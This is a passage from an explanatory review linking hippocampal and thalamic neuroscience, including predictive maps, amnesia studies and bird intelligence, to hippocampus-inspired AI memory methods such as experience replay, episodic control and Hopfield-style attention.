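The successor representation may instead be in the subiculum, the main output of the hippocampus. In *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping*, Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues (2026) calculated successor representations from simulated place cells and the paths of real rodents. Rodents often run along walls and linger in corners, and many of the resulting simulated cells came to represent walls and corners. By one standard test, 36 per cent responded to boundaries, compared with 41 per cent of recorded cells in the subiculum.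 The subiculum also seemed to predict further ahead than CA1. If Bennett and colleagues are right, CA1 mainly represents where the animal is, and the subiculum represents where it usually goes from there. That would fit the locked-door result, though nobody has yet recorded from the subiculum in such an experiment.

The theory also offers an explanation of grid cells. An eigenvector of *M* is a pattern of activity across places that *M* only scales up or down. In a square room, these patterns are waves that repeat across the floor, and the review *Predictive representations* (2024) says that grid cells resemble them. An animal could use the broadest waves to smooth out errors in its map and to find doorways, which make good intermediate goals. Like the eigenvectors, real grids line up with the walls of a square room and break into repeated pieces in a maze of parallel corridors. But in a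 rectangular room, the theory allows different spacing along the long and short walls, while real grids have roughly the same spacing in every direction. A related model produced more even grids when its cells could not have negative firing rates, so this problem may be fixable.

### The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine

The successor representation describes one environment and must be relearned for the next. But a person entering an unfamiliar building already knows that walking equal distances south, east, north and west leads back to the start. In *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine*, Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2020) built a model that learns such rules once and reuses them in new environments. They named it after Tolman and after Howard Eichenbaum, who studied how the hippocampus stores relations between things.

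The model keeps the structure of an environment separate from its contents. One group of units, which stands for part of the entorhinal cortex, represents an abstract location. A second group represents what the model senses. A third, the hippocampus, links the two. At each step, the model does the following:

1. It uses the latest action, such as "go north", to update the abstract location.
2. It retrieves the memory linked to that location and predicts what it will sense there.
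3. It compares the prediction with what it actually senses, then stores the new link by Hebbian learning.

The links change at every step and belong to one environment. The weights that update the location change slowly, over training in many environments, and the model uses them in every environment. These weights work only if the model gives a place the same code whichever way it arrives. Likewise, in a family tree, "uncle" must lead to the same person as "father" followed by "brother".

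After this training, the model can infer links it has never encountered. If it learns that Bob is Cat's brother and that Cat is Fran's mother, it can infer that Fran is Bob's niece. In one spatial example, 18 steps are enough to visit every place, and a model that has learned the rules can then infer all 42 links between neighbouring places.

The location units came to resemble grid cells, and the linking units came to resemble place cells, although nobody had programmed either pattern. When a rat enters a different room, its place cells start firing in new locations that seem random, a change called remapping. Whittington and colleagues used the model to predict that a place cell would tend to move to a spot where the same grid cells fire as before. They tested this in existing recordings from seven rats and four mice by measuring how strongly a grid cell fired at the peak of a place cell's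 field in each of two rooms. The correlation between rooms was 0.32 in the rats and 0.27 in the mice, compared with 0.31 in the model. These correlations are modest and come from only 115 pairs of cells in the rats and 64 in the mice, but random remapping would have put them near zero.

### Clones for places that look the same

Hotel corridors can look identical on every floor, and a map with only one state for each sight would merge them. Suppose an animal experiences the sequences A, C, E and B, C, D. If C is a single state, the map also allows A, C, D, which never happens. *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (George, Rikhye and colleagues, 2021) describes a model with several copies of C, called clones. All the clones respond to the same sight, but one becomes active after A and leads to E, while another becomes active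 after B and leads to D.

The model learns the probabilities of moving from one clone to another by repeatedly estimating which clones were active, then adjusting those probabilities to make its whole experience more likely. In one test, it learned the layout of a room from a random walk of 50,000 steps. The room had 48 locations but only four colours, so seeing a colour gave little information about position. The walk averaged more than 1,000 visits per location, far more than a rat would need.

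The model learns much faster when it can reuse a map. George and colleagues kept the links from one room and let the model learn only which sights went with which clones in another room of the same shape. It learned the new room completely once it had visited every location. After visiting only the edge, it could plan a shortcut through the unvisited middle. To plan, the model spreads activity forward from its current clone until it reaches the goal, then traces the route back.

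Clones also behave like some real cells. Rats that alternate between left and right turns develop "splitter" cells, which fire in the shared stretch before the turn, but only when the rat is heading to one particular side. The model develops them too. When animals must run four laps to earn a reward, some hippocampal cells fire most on a particular lap, and both this model and the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine reproduce this.

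### Watching a map form

*Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus* (Sun, Winnubst and colleagues, 2025) examines how such maps develop. Eleven mice ran on a ball through two virtual corridors. Early in each corridor, a pattern on the wall indicated whether water would be available at a nearer or a farther spot. The corridors were otherwise identical, with several plain grey stretches, so a mouse had to remember the pattern after it disappeared. The researchers imaged about 4,700 CA1 cells per mouse in a typical session and could follow nearly 4,000 of them across days or weeks.

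At first, many cells fired in all the grey stretches. The patterns for different grey stretches within one corridor became distinct early on. Then activity just before the further reward spot began to differ between the two corridors, and finally so did activity just before the nearer spot. Eventually, most pairs of identical-looking positions had almost completely separate codes. The beginning and end of the two corridors kept similar codes, which makes sense because a mouse there could not yet know which reward would come next.

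Sun and colleagues trained several models to predict what the mouse would sense next, then compared the models' activity with the mice's:

| Model | Separate codes by the end? | Same order of learning as the mice? |
|---|---|---|
| Clone-structured graph | Yes | Yes |
| Simple recurrent network with competition between units | Yes | No |
| Network of spiking neurons with Hebbian learning and competition | Yes | No |
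| Simple recurrent network without competition | No | Does not apply |
| LSTM | Only if training penalised similar codes | Does not apply |
| Transformer | Not by default | Does not apply |

Several very different models reached the same final state, so the order of learning is the most informative test. That order favours the clone-structured graph, but only for one task, and not every mouse followed the average order. The comparison left out the successor representation and the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine. Sun and colleagues note that the successor representation needs a ready-made list of states, whereas their mice had to discover the states.

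The mice could reuse the finished map when the patterns changed. Three of them later had to learn new patterns for the same two reward spots, which took 147 trials on average, compared with 483 for the original patterns. Their hippocampal activity stayed much the same everywhere except at the patterns. The researchers also sometimes lengthened the grey stretch before the nearer spot. When the pattern had indicated the further spot, the cells switched early to the code for the area just before that further spot, as if the mouse thought it had already passed the nearer one. When the nearer spot came into view, the code switched back.

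The LSTM and the transformer predicted the next input accurately without forming separate codes for identical-looking places, so the need to predict can't by itself explain why the mouse hippocampus forms such codes. Separate codes might instead make a map easier to reuse or to plan with.

### Planning by running ahead

A successor representation averages over everything that might happen, so it can't show an animal one possible route at a time. The hippocampus also seems able to represent routes individually. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded from CA3 while rats paused at a fork in a maze. The cells' activity represented positions ahead of the rat, first down one arm and then down the other. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) argues that checking options one after another is a sign of step-by-step planning rather than a successor representation.

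Stachenfeld and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus might combine the two methods by simulating a few steps ahead and then using the successor representation for everything beyond. This would help the rat with the blocked route. From A, it would look one step ahead to B, whose row it has already corrected, and see that it can no longer reach the reward at C.

Replay could also do some of the planning in advance. According to *REMI* (2025), hippocampal sequences during rest can run through places the animal has never visited. In 2018 Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed that an animal should next replay the step with the highest product of "need" and "gain". Each replayed step updates the value of one action in one state. Need is how often the animal can expect to be in that state again, as given by a row of the successor representation. Gain is how much the update would improve its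 choice there.

This rule explains why replay runs in both directions. Suppose a rat that can turn back at any point has just found food at C. Updating B would improve the rat's choice there, but updating A wouldn't help until B has been updated, so replay should run backwards from C. Before the rat sets off again, need is highest for the places just ahead, so replay should tend to run forwards.

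The rule shows that replay would be useful for planning, but not that rats use it to plan. Anna Gillespie and colleagues reported in 2021 that replay in their maze did not predict where rats would go next. It favoured places where the rats had found rewards before and places they had not visited for a while, which looks more like maintaining memories than planning. Forward sequences at a fork are better evidence of planning because they occur when the rat is choosing a path, but recordings alone can't show that the choice depends on them.

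### Can people with amnesia imagine?

If the hippocampus builds possible futures, people who lose it should have trouble imagining them. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* recounts that in 1992 someone asked H.M., a patient with amnesia, what he thought he would do the next day, and he answered, "whatever is beneficial". Two other patients with amnesia, K.C. and D.B., could not imagine their own futures either, but their brain damage was widespread.

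In 2007 Demis Hassabis, who later co-founded DeepMind, and his colleagues asked five patients with damage mainly in the hippocampus to imagine scenes such as lying on a white sandy beach in a tropical bay. According to *From memory to prospection*, healthy volunteers described detailed, connected scenes, while some patients could imagine only the sky. *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* describes the main problem as spatial, because the patients could not combine the parts of a scene into a coherent whole.

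Hassabis and his colleagues think the hippocampus constructs scenes, whether remembered, expected or invented. Another explanation is that people imagine the future by recombining details of past events, and amnesic patients can't retrieve those details. The task of imagining a beach fits the first explanation well because the scene doesn't have to be personal or set in the future, although remembering real beaches would presumably still help.

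Larry Squire and colleagues reported a conflicting result in 2010. They asked five patients with hippocampal damage, and one with more extensive damage to the temporal lobes, to describe plausible events in their near future. The patients did this normally. Eleanor Maguire and Hassabis disputed the conclusion in a published reply. The two studies are hard to compare because a person can describe a plausible dinner next week largely from general knowledge, while the beach task was meant to test whether a scene holds together in space. Squire's hippocampal patients also had only a modest loss of recent memory, so they may have kept more hippocampal function than the patients given the beach task.

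Surviving tissue matters in other cases too. One of the five patients in the 2007 study, P01, imagined scenes normally despite dense amnesia. In *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010) compared him with Jon, who has had amnesia since childhood and could also imagine normally. Both men had lost about half the volume of each hippocampus, but brain scans showed activity in what remained. One team found that another patient, H.C., whose hippocampus did not develop normally, had trouble describing future events, but a different team found that she could describe them.

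Patients with hippocampal damage can also manage some kinds of "what if" thinking. In *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, Mullally and Maguire (2014) asked them to work out how events might have gone differently. The patients could add and rearrange elements and change the order of events about as well as healthy volunteers, so they are unlikely to have a general inability to think about things that aren't real. The lesion evidence supports a narrower role for the hippocampus, in building detailed and spatially coherent scenes, but the conflicting cases leave even that uncertain.

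### Is prediction special to the hippocampus?

Theories of the neocortex also treat prediction as its main task. In Hawkins's first book, every cortical area predicts its own input, and in Randall O'Reilly's theory, the cortex learns from predictions that it sends to the pulvinar. Clones also have a cortical counterpart in a 2016 model of sequence memory by Hawkins and Subutai Ahmad, which uses different cells in one column for the same input in different contexts.

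Brain recordings also show predictive activity outside the hippocampus. Ekman, Kusch and colleagues (2023), in *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events*, repeatedly showed people four items in a fixed order and found activity resembling a successor representation in both V1 and the hippocampus. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* argues from experiments on rats with brain damage that the prefrontal cortex may also hold a successor representation.

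Activity in V1 could still depend on the hippocampus. In 2021 Peter Finnie, Robert Komorowski and Mark Bear repeatedly showed mice a fixed sequence of striped patterns. V1 in healthy mice came to respond to an expected pattern even when the researchers left it out, but V1 in mice with hippocampal damage did not. V1 in the damaged mice could still learn to respond more strongly to a single familiar pattern, so the damage had not prevented all learning there.

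The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine suggests that the neocortex can predict whatever resembles long experience but needs the hippocampus to predict from something that has happened only once. The model's slowly changing weights encode how places in general fit together, but it can't predict what is behind a particular door until its hippocampal part has linked that location to something it has sensed. That would fit H.M.'s trouble finding the hospital bathroom.

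Finnie's experiment doesn't show whether the hippocampus is needed to learn the prediction or to make it, because the mice had hippocampal damage throughout the many times they saw the sequence. A better test would silence the hippocampus only after V1 had learned to anticipate the sequence. If V1 still responded when an expected pattern was left out, the hippocampus would be needed only for learning the prediction.

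## How much intelligence survives when one of these structures is damaged or absent?

Some children lose a large part of the hippocampus around birth and still learn to talk, read and do arithmetic. Their condition, developmental amnesia, follows a shortage of oxygen to the brain early in life and severely impairs their memory for events. These patients can help show whether learning language and general knowledge requires an intact hippocampus, which H.M. could not show because he had 27 years to learn both before his operation.

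### Growing up with a small hippocampus

*Hippocampal and diencephalic pathology in developmental amnesia* (Dzieciol, Bachevalier and colleagues, 2017) describes 18 patients aged 11 to 35, the largest series at the time. Most had been short of oxygen around birth, often because they were premature, but three were 4, 9 and 15 years old when it happened. The patients' hippocampi were 28 to 62 per cent smaller than the average for healthy people.

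*Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) reports mean scores of 95 for IQ and 61 for memory in patients with developmental amnesia, on scales where the average is 100. The healthy comparison group averaged 108 for memory. The patients had normal vocabularies and arithmetic. They scored 1.2 standard deviations below the comparison group when recognising new material, but 3.8 below when recalling it, which is lower than almost any healthy person would score.

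An IQ of 95 is ordinary, but it may reflect some loss. Dzieciol and colleagues found that the patients scored about one standard deviation, or roughly 15 points, below the comparison group, though not reliably below the general population. Elward and Vargha-Khadem call the scores normal compared with either group, which is too generous. Part of the gap may come from the comparison group, since the researchers recruited some of its members through university advertisements.

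The definition of the condition also affects the average. Doctors diagnose developmental amnesia only in patients without a general cognitive impairment, so a child left with such an impairment by the same injury would not be in the series. The series shows that near-normal intelligence can develop with a badly damaged hippocampus, but not how often it does.

Daily life was harder for the patients than you would expect from their IQ scores. All but one went to mainstream schools, but most needed extra help with organisation and exams from about age 11, and most left education by 16. As adults they had trouble living independently and finding steady jobs with prospects. An IQ test takes an hour or two and supplies nearly all the information needed to answer it, so it doesn't require anyone to remember what they agreed to do yesterday. These patients kept most of their ability to solve unfamiliar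 problems but lost part of their ability to learn.

### Jon and KA

Jon, the best known of the 18, was born prematurely and had severe breathing problems. Elward and Vargha-Khadem describe a day when the lift at an underground station near their laboratory was out of order and he had to climb 171 steps. When he reached the laboratory, he had no memory of the climb and said he had taken the lift. When asked how he knew, he replied, "I always take the lift!" He had learned what usually happened on these trips without remembering any one of them.

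In one experiment, Jon and two people of similar age and IQ watched old newsreels about events such as the Hindenburg disaster. After one viewing, he recalled much less than they did. After four viewings, he recalled as much as they did when tested immediately, but less the next day. When he chose answers from a list, he did about as well as they did.

Another experiment compared Jon with eight university students, whose general knowledge was slightly worse than his. The students could reliably recall a set of new facts after three rounds of learning, while Jon knew only half of his after six. On a final test 12 weeks after the first of two learning sessions, Jon recalled 17 per cent of the facts from the first session and 33 per cent from the second, compared with 20 and 41 per cent for the students. The gap had narrowed because the students had forgotten most of what they learned.

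The contrast is even sharper in KA, a Frenchman who lost oxygen at birth. Jonin, Calia and colleagues (2019), in *Refining understanding of working memory buffers through the construct of binding*, report that he had lost more than 55 per cent of his hippocampal volume and had an IQ of 97 and a memory quotient of 53. A percentile gives the share of healthy people who score lower:

| Test | KA's percentile |
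|---|---|
| Switching between numbers and letters | 80 |
| General knowledge | 75 |
| Reasoning about visual patterns | 63 |
| Recognising faces after a delay | 50 |
| Repeating strings of digits | 16 |
| Recalling stories after a delay | 0.1 |
| Recalling word pairs after a delay | 0.1 |

KA also had a subtle memory problem over intervals of a few seconds. He could remember coloured shapes, but not which colour went with which shape when the two were separate items. Jonin, Besson and colleagues found in *Superior explicit memory despite severe developmental amnesia* that his knowledge was normal to superior even when he had to answer very quickly, so he was probably not piecing the answers together from fragments of remembered events.

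### Must facts pass through the hippocampus?

Patients with developmental amnesia remember few events but know far more facts, which suggests that people don't learn facts only through memories of events. One common theory is that facts begin as such memories. A child hears one morning that Paris is the capital of France, the hippocampus stores the episode, and over time the neocortex keeps the fact while the rest fades. If people could learn facts only in this way, these patients would know about as few facts as they remember events.

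Adults who lose their hippocampus give the theory more support. A patient called PS, whose brain ran short of oxygen when she was 40, kept her old vocabulary but did poorly with words that had entered the language and people who had become famous since then. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (Duff, Covington and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which H.M. tried to learn eight rare words, such as "quotidian". Healthy people needed about seven rounds to learn them, but H.M. had learned none after 20, and the researchers estimated that he would have needed 335.

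Elward and Vargha-Khadem suggest that a young brain can reorganise itself to learn facts without relying much on the hippocampus, while an adult brain keeps relying on its damaged system. There may be no sharp age limit, because people injured in middle childhood or early adolescence can have much the same pattern of memory loss as those injured at birth. Early and adult injuries are also hard to compare, because damage in adults usually extends beyond the hippocampus and nobody has given both groups the same tests while matching the extent of their damage.

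The theory of complementary learning systems can explain the children's knowledge fairly well, because in that theory the neocortex learns a little from every experience, even without replay. A child hears common words thousands of times, mixed in with everything else, so ordinary life could provide the repetition that usually comes from replay.

The way patients learn in the laboratory fits this explanation. *Slowly learned but not forgotten* (Pauly-Takacs and Moulin, 2025) describes CJ, a boy who became amnesic after brain tumours at 11 and later learned what 12 abbreviations stood for. He needed far more repetition than his younger sister, but five years later he still knew nine of them and she knew three. He rarely knew where he had learned them. He said he knew "IMF" from a television quiz and had known "NCP", the name of a car park company, for nine years. The comparison rests on two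 children, and CJ may have come across some of the abbreviations elsewhere, but other patients have also learned slowly and forgotten little.

The method of practice matters too. Patients with developmental amnesia who practised facts by trying to recall them could later answer about 35 per cent of the questions. A different group, who practised with multiple-choice questions and also saw videos of the same material, answered 85 per cent. The videos may have helped, but the result suggests that good recognition can partly make up for poor recall.

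Duff and colleagues think researchers have gradually lowered the standard of proof for the claim that people can learn facts without the hippocampus. Researchers first asked whether hippocampal damage harms memory for facts as well as for events. Later they asked whether amnesic patients could learn any facts at all, and some took any score above zero as evidence for the claim. According to Duff and colleagues, no study has yet shown patients learning arbitrary new facts as fast and as well as healthy people. Hippocampal damage may also affect old knowledge, since adults with such damage could list only about half as many features of common words, such as "shirt", as other people could.

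These findings are compatible if the neocortex can learn facts by itself, but more slowly and perhaps less richly. A person could then acquire a normal vocabulary without the hippocampus, even though normal learning requires it.

People can also use old knowledge when the hippocampus suddenly stops working properly. *Memory and Resting-State Connectivity in Acute Transient Global Amnesia* reports that patients with this condition, which typically lasts for hours, had severe trouble remembering new material but scored normally on a test of general knowledge. A few hours is too short for the kind of reorganisation that might explain the childhood cases.

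### What was left of the hippocampus, and what else was damaged

All the patients with developmental amnesia had some hippocampal tissue left, which may have helped them. Brain scans showed that Jon's hippocampus was more active for the few events he recollected than for events he merely knew had happened. But Duff and colleagues cite an estimate that a hippocampus 40 per cent smaller than normal has lost nearly all its neurons, in which case the remaining tissue could do very little.

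Chareyron, Chong and colleagues (2024), in *Anatomo-functional changes in neural substrates of cognitive memory in developmental amnesia*, provide evidence against that estimate. In 23 patients, the size of the remaining hippocampus correlated with intelligence, working memory and recall. The surviving tissue may therefore support some thinking as well as memory. However, the correlation with intelligence could also arise because a worse shortage of oxygen both shrinks the hippocampus and damages other parts of the brain that intelligence depends on.

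An older study by Isaacs, Vargha-Khadem and colleagues, *Developmental amnesia and its relationship to degree of hippocampal atrophy*, found no such link with IQ. It compared teenagers born prematurely, whose hippocampi were on average 8 to 9 per cent smaller than normal, with teenagers who had developmental amnesia, whose hippocampi were 40 per cent smaller. The two groups had similar IQs, but only the amnesic group had widespread memory problems. The researchers suggest that disabling amnesia appears once each hippocampus is about 20 to 30 per cent smaller than normal.

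The oxygen shortage also harmed other structures. Dzieciol and colleagues could not see the mammillary bodies, two small structures that connect the hippocampus to the thalamus, in 12 of their 18 patients. The thalamus or parts of it were 11 to 20 per cent smaller than in healthy people, depending on the measure. Patients with a larger front and middle part of the thalamus did much better on delayed visual memory (a correlation of 0.78), while the size of the hippocampus made no difference. Chareyron and colleagues also found severe damage in the thalamus, and milder damage in areas such as the amygdala and the caudate (part of the basal ganglia).

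This extra damage makes it harder to attribute the amnesia to the hippocampus alone, but it also makes the patients' IQ scores more impressive, since the scores were preserved despite damage to the thalamus as well.

### Strokes in the thalamus

A stroke can destroy a small part of the thalamus and spare the rest of the brain. Hwang, Shine and colleagues (2021), in *Neuropsychological evidence of multi-domain network hubs in the human thalamus*, compared 20 people with lasting damage confined to the thalamus with 21 people who had damage of similar size elsewhere, mostly in grey matter. The groups had similar IQs, but the thalamic patients did worse on four of the ten other tests. The table gives the average scores in standard deviations above or below the population average:

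| Test | Thalamic damage | Damage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Switching between numbers and letters | −2.15 | 0.30 |
| Naming pictures | −0.29 | 0.30 |
| Recalling a word list after 30 minutes | −0.73 | 0.45 |
| Recognising the words after 30 minutes | −1.36 | 0.12 |

The thalamic patients were not reliably worse at copying a complex figure or at a simpler version of the switching test, so poor vision or slow hands can't easily explain the results. Twelve of them had clear problems in several areas of thinking, while the other eight failed one test or none. The damage in the twelve overlapped in the front and middle of the left thalamus, and none of the eight had damage at that spot.

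Hwang and colleagues think damage there has broad effects because the area is a hub, connected to many cortical networks. They used brain scans of healthy people to measure how evenly each point in the thalamus divides its connections among seven networks. The score is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares, so it ranges from 0 for a point connected to one network to about 0.86 for a point connected equally to all seven. Points where damage caused broad problems tended to score higher than points where it caused narrow problems or none, although the two sets of scores overlapped heavily.

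Greater overall impairment does not seem to explain why the twelve patients had problems on so many tests. Hwang and colleagues compared them with 145 people who had damage outside the thalamus, and eleven of the twelve had problems on more tests than people in that group with similar average scores. Lesions outside the thalamus could have equally broad effects, but those that did were on average more than 20 times as large.

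It's harder to tell which part of the thalamus was responsible, because a stroke also cuts any fibres that run through the damaged area. One bundle, the mammillothalamic tract, carries signals from the mammillary bodies to the anterior nuclei of the thalamus. This tract is part of a route from the hippocampus to the neocortex, so cutting it could cause amnesia even if the nearby thalamic cells had no role in memory.

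Vidal, Danet and colleagues (2025), in *A reappraisal of the role of the mammillothalamic tract in memory deficits*, tested this possibility in 40 people with thalamic strokes. They checked each person's scan for damage to the tract and asked everyone to learn 16 words. Among the 28 people with strokes on the left side only, the nine with a damaged tract remembered far fewer words than the 19 with an intact one. Some strokes damaged the same hub region but spared the tract, and those patients remembered the words much better.

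Vidal and colleagues conclude that damage to the tract, not to the hub, caused the memory loss. This probably explains much of the loss, but the evidence doesn't rule out a contribution from nearby cells. A stroke that reaches the tract may also destroy different cells from one that misses it, and they accept that nobody can fully separate tract damage from cell damage in patients. Their analysis also implicated damaged fibres between the thalamus and the frontal lobe.

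Damage to the tract is a weaker explanation for the other problems Hwang and colleagues found. In the newer study, language difficulties were milder and did not consistently follow such damage. The study did not test switching between numbers and letters, the task on which Hwang's thalamic patients did worst. KA did well on that task even though doctors could not find his mammillothalamic tract on a scan and his anterior thalamic nuclei had shrunk. His brain had decades to adapt, but his score suggests that damage elsewhere in the thalamus causes the switching problem. The mediodorsal nucleus is a plausible site because silencing it in animals impairs similar abilities.

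These cases don't show how much intelligence would survive without a thalamus. The strokes were small and mostly on one side, and Hwang's sample included few people with damage towards the back of the thalamus. Losing the whole thalamus would cut the neocortex off from nearly all the senses, so failing a test would be weak evidence that a person had lost the ability to reason.

### Intelligence without a layered neocortex

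Birds lack a neocortex, so they let researchers ask whether intelligence needs one. According to *The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers*, some birds can make tools, handle abstract numbers, reason about causes and anticipate the future. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* states that crows and parrots match chimpanzees in cognitive ability, although their brains weigh 1 to 25 grams and a chimpanzee's weighs about 400 grams.

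Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago. Both have a pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the neocortex and hippocampus in mammals. In birds, most of it looks like clusters of neurons rather than a layered sheet. Biologists generally accept that one region, the Wulst, corresponds to the neocortex, but they disagree about a much larger region, the dorsal ventricular ridge.

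In *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain*, Stacho, Herold and colleagues (2020) found that the bird forebrain is more ordered than it had seemed. They passed polarised light through slices of pigeon brain to see which way the nerve fibres ran, then used tracers to follow connections in pigeons and barn owls. In the sensory areas, fibres ran along layer-like bands and across them in column-like bundles. One band received signals from the thalamus and exchanged signals with the bands next to it. Cells in some bands also sent long fibres to distant areas. The areas for sight, hearing and touch all had this arrangement, which resembles the repeated circuit of the mammalian neocortex.

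But Stacho and colleagues did not find this arrangement in the areas that combine information or control movement, where the fibres formed a patchwork with no single plan. One of these areas, the nidopallium caudolaterale, is the part of a crow's brain most like the prefrontal cortex in function, although its layout is among the least like that of neocortex. It seems especially important for flexible behaviour, and *Cell-type specific pallial circuits shape categorical tuning responses in the crow telencephalon* describes cells there that represent the number of items in a set, information in working memory and planned movements.

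Stacho and colleagues suggest that birds and mammals inherited their sensory circuit from their common ancestor, while others think the two groups evolved it separately. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes a long dispute between biologists who compared adult brain circuits and biologists who compared embryos. In 2025, two teams tried to combine these approaches by measuring gene activity in individual cells.

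Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues concluded in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* that the similar circuits evolved separately. For *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025) built an atlas of cell types in the chicken pallium and compared it with other species. The University of the Basque Country's summary of both studies, *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals*, explains that the pallium has broadly equivalent functions in birds and mammals but develops differently and contains neurons with different molecular identities. The studies have not settled how pallial regions match across species, which *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* describes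 as a long-standing debate.

If birds inherited the circuit, a supporter of Mountcastle could say that crows use a version of the neocortical circuit, at least for their senses. If it evolved twice, it may be a particularly good way to process sensory signals, but one that animals can build from different cells. Either way, birds show that complex thinking does not require six layers throughout the brain areas that do it.

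Birds do have the other two structures, however, so they are not an example of intelligence without a thalamus or hippocampus. Their thalamus sends sensory signals to the pallium. *Neural correlates of appetitive extinction learning* reports that part of the pigeon's hippocampal system was active early in learning that a signal no longer led to a reward. Still, birds and mammals could both have these structures simply because their common ancestor did, so their presence in every intelligent bird does not prove that intelligence needs them.

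### Necessary for what, and sufficient with what?

One convincing case of an ability without a particular structure is enough to show that the structure isn't necessary for that ability. Showing that it is necessary is much harder, because damage to the structure may also have cut fibres passing through it, and another brain might manage without the structure.

| Case | Evidence about necessity | Evidence about sufficiency |
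|---|---|---|
| Developmental amnesia | Near-normal IQ and vocabulary don't require a full-sized hippocampus; normal memory for events probably does | A neocortex with a damaged hippocampus and a working thalamus can support near-normal IQ |
| Hippocampal damage in adults | Fast learning of new facts depends on the hippocampus or nearby tissue | The rest of the brain can use much of what it already knows |
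| Thalamic stroke | Some kinds of memory and flexible thinking depend on parts of the thalamus or its fibre tracts | The remaining thalamus is not always enough to support them |
| Crows and parrots | Complex problem-solving doesn't require a six-layered neocortex | A bird's pallium is enough when it works with a thalamus and hippocampus |

None of these cases tests whether a neocortex is sufficient by itself. That would require an animal or person whose neocortex worked well without either a thalamus or a hippocampus, and no known case is close to that. KA had an average IQ despite losing more than half of his hippocampus and having shrunken anterior thalamic nuclei, but the rest of his thalamus still connected his neocortex to the world.

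## Have memory systems modelled on the hippocampus improved AI?

Several teams have built AI systems with a part modelled on the hippocampus, and some have measured how much worse the system does without it. Engineers can remove that part and leave the rest of the program unchanged. Patients are an uncertain guide to what a single brain structure contributes, because strokes and oxygen shortages rarely damage only one.

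### Replay in a game-playing program

In 2015 DeepMind described DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. Its neural network estimated how many points each possible move would eventually earn. The program kept a long list of recent experiences, each made up of a screen, a move, any points gained and the next screen. It trained the network on random samples from this list, a method called experience replay.

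Neighbouring moments in a game look almost identical. A network that learned from them in order would tend to overwrite what it knew about the rest of the game, much like the network that practised only the penguin. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) explains that sampling from a list of stored experiences avoids this by mixing older and newer ones. Sampling also lets the network learn from a rare event more than once.

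When the DeepMind team switched off replay, DQN's best average score fell from 317 to 10 in the game Breakout and from 2,894 to 1,003 in Seaquest.

The DQN team called replay biologically inspired, but Long-Ji Lin had described the method in 1992, two years before Wilson and McNaughton reported some of the best-known biological evidence for replay, in sleeping rats. DQN's version is also much simpler than the rat's. It picks single moments at random, whereas rats often replay a whole path in order.

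Later programs were more selective about what they replayed. *Prioritized Experience Replay* favours the moments from which the network still has most to learn, and it beat random replay in 41 of 49 games. Three years later, Mattar and Daw proposed that animals replay the most useful steps, so a similar idea was already working in AI before their theory appeared. Replay is now a standard tool, and Rawlinson and Kowadlo list it as one of three main ways to reduce forgetting, along with protecting important weights and reserving separate weights for new material.

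### Acting on single memories

DQN uses its stored experiences only to train the network that selects its moves. In episodic control, which Máté Lengyel and Peter Dayan proposed in 2007, an agent uses its memories directly to choose what to do. An animal that once found food by turning left at a certain tree can turn left there again, long before a slow learner has worked out how good each turn is on average.

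*Model-Free Episodic Control* (2016) turned this into a program for Atari games. For each move, the program records the situations in which it made that move and the rewards that followed. In a familiar situation, it repeats the move that worked best. In a new one, it estimates each move's reward by averaging what that move earned in the most similar situations. If a move earned 80 points in one and 60 in another, the estimate is 70.

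The program performed well even in three-dimensional environments where states almost never repeated, although a table of memories might seem to depend on the same situation coming up twice. The Atari games are unusually well suited to such a table, because the program met exactly the same state again between 10 and 60 per cent of the time.

*Neural Episodic Control* (2017) added a network that learns which situations count as similar. It turns each screen into a key that changes slowly, while the value stored under that key changes quickly. The program needed about a tenth as much play as earlier agents designed to learn from little data, including one with prioritised replay, but the agent with prioritised replay overtook it later in training. The theory of complementary learning systems would predict this pattern, since a fast memory helps most before the slow learner has had enough practice.

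Researchers therefore began to combine the two. *Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks* (2018) used a table of memories to speed up DQN's training, and compared the table to the hippocampus and the network to the striatum. *Agentic Episodic Control* (2025) describes later versions that link related experiences in a graph or group similar situations. Its own method uses a language model to add meaning to what the program stores. Episodic control is now used mainly to help other learning methods, partly because it suits environments where the same action nearly always has the same result. In roulette, for example, a program that remembers its best outcomes would keep betting on a number that had won once.

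### Attention as an associative memory

Completing a memory from a fragment, the job that Marr gave to CA3, also has a long history in computing. In 1982 John Hopfield described a network that stores patterns and settles into the one most like its cue. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, designed a version for patterns made of any numbers, and found that its rule for recalling a pattern is the same as attention in a transformer:

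softmax(*β* *q* *K*ᵀ) *V*

Here *q* is the query, *K* lists the keys and *V* lists the values. Softmax, described earlier, turns the matches between the query and the keys into shares, and a larger *β* gives the best match a larger share.

This can serve as a memory for whole patterns if each stored pattern is both a key and a value. For example, the memory might hold A = (1, 1, 1, 1), B = (1, −1, 1, −1) and C = (1, 1, −1, −1), and the cue might be A with its last number missing, (1, 1, 1, 0).

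1. The cue matches A by 3, and B and C by 1 each.
2. If *β* is 2, softmax gives A 96 per cent of the total and B and C about 2 per cent each.
3. Blending the patterns in these shares gives (1, 0.96, 0.96, 0.93).

The memory returns 0.93 for the missing number, close to the correct value of 1. Using the retrieved pattern as a new cue raises the number to 0.998. But if *β* is only 0.1, the shares are 38, 31 and 31 per cent, and the memory returns −0.24 for the missing number. The retrieved pattern is then close to the average of all three patterns.

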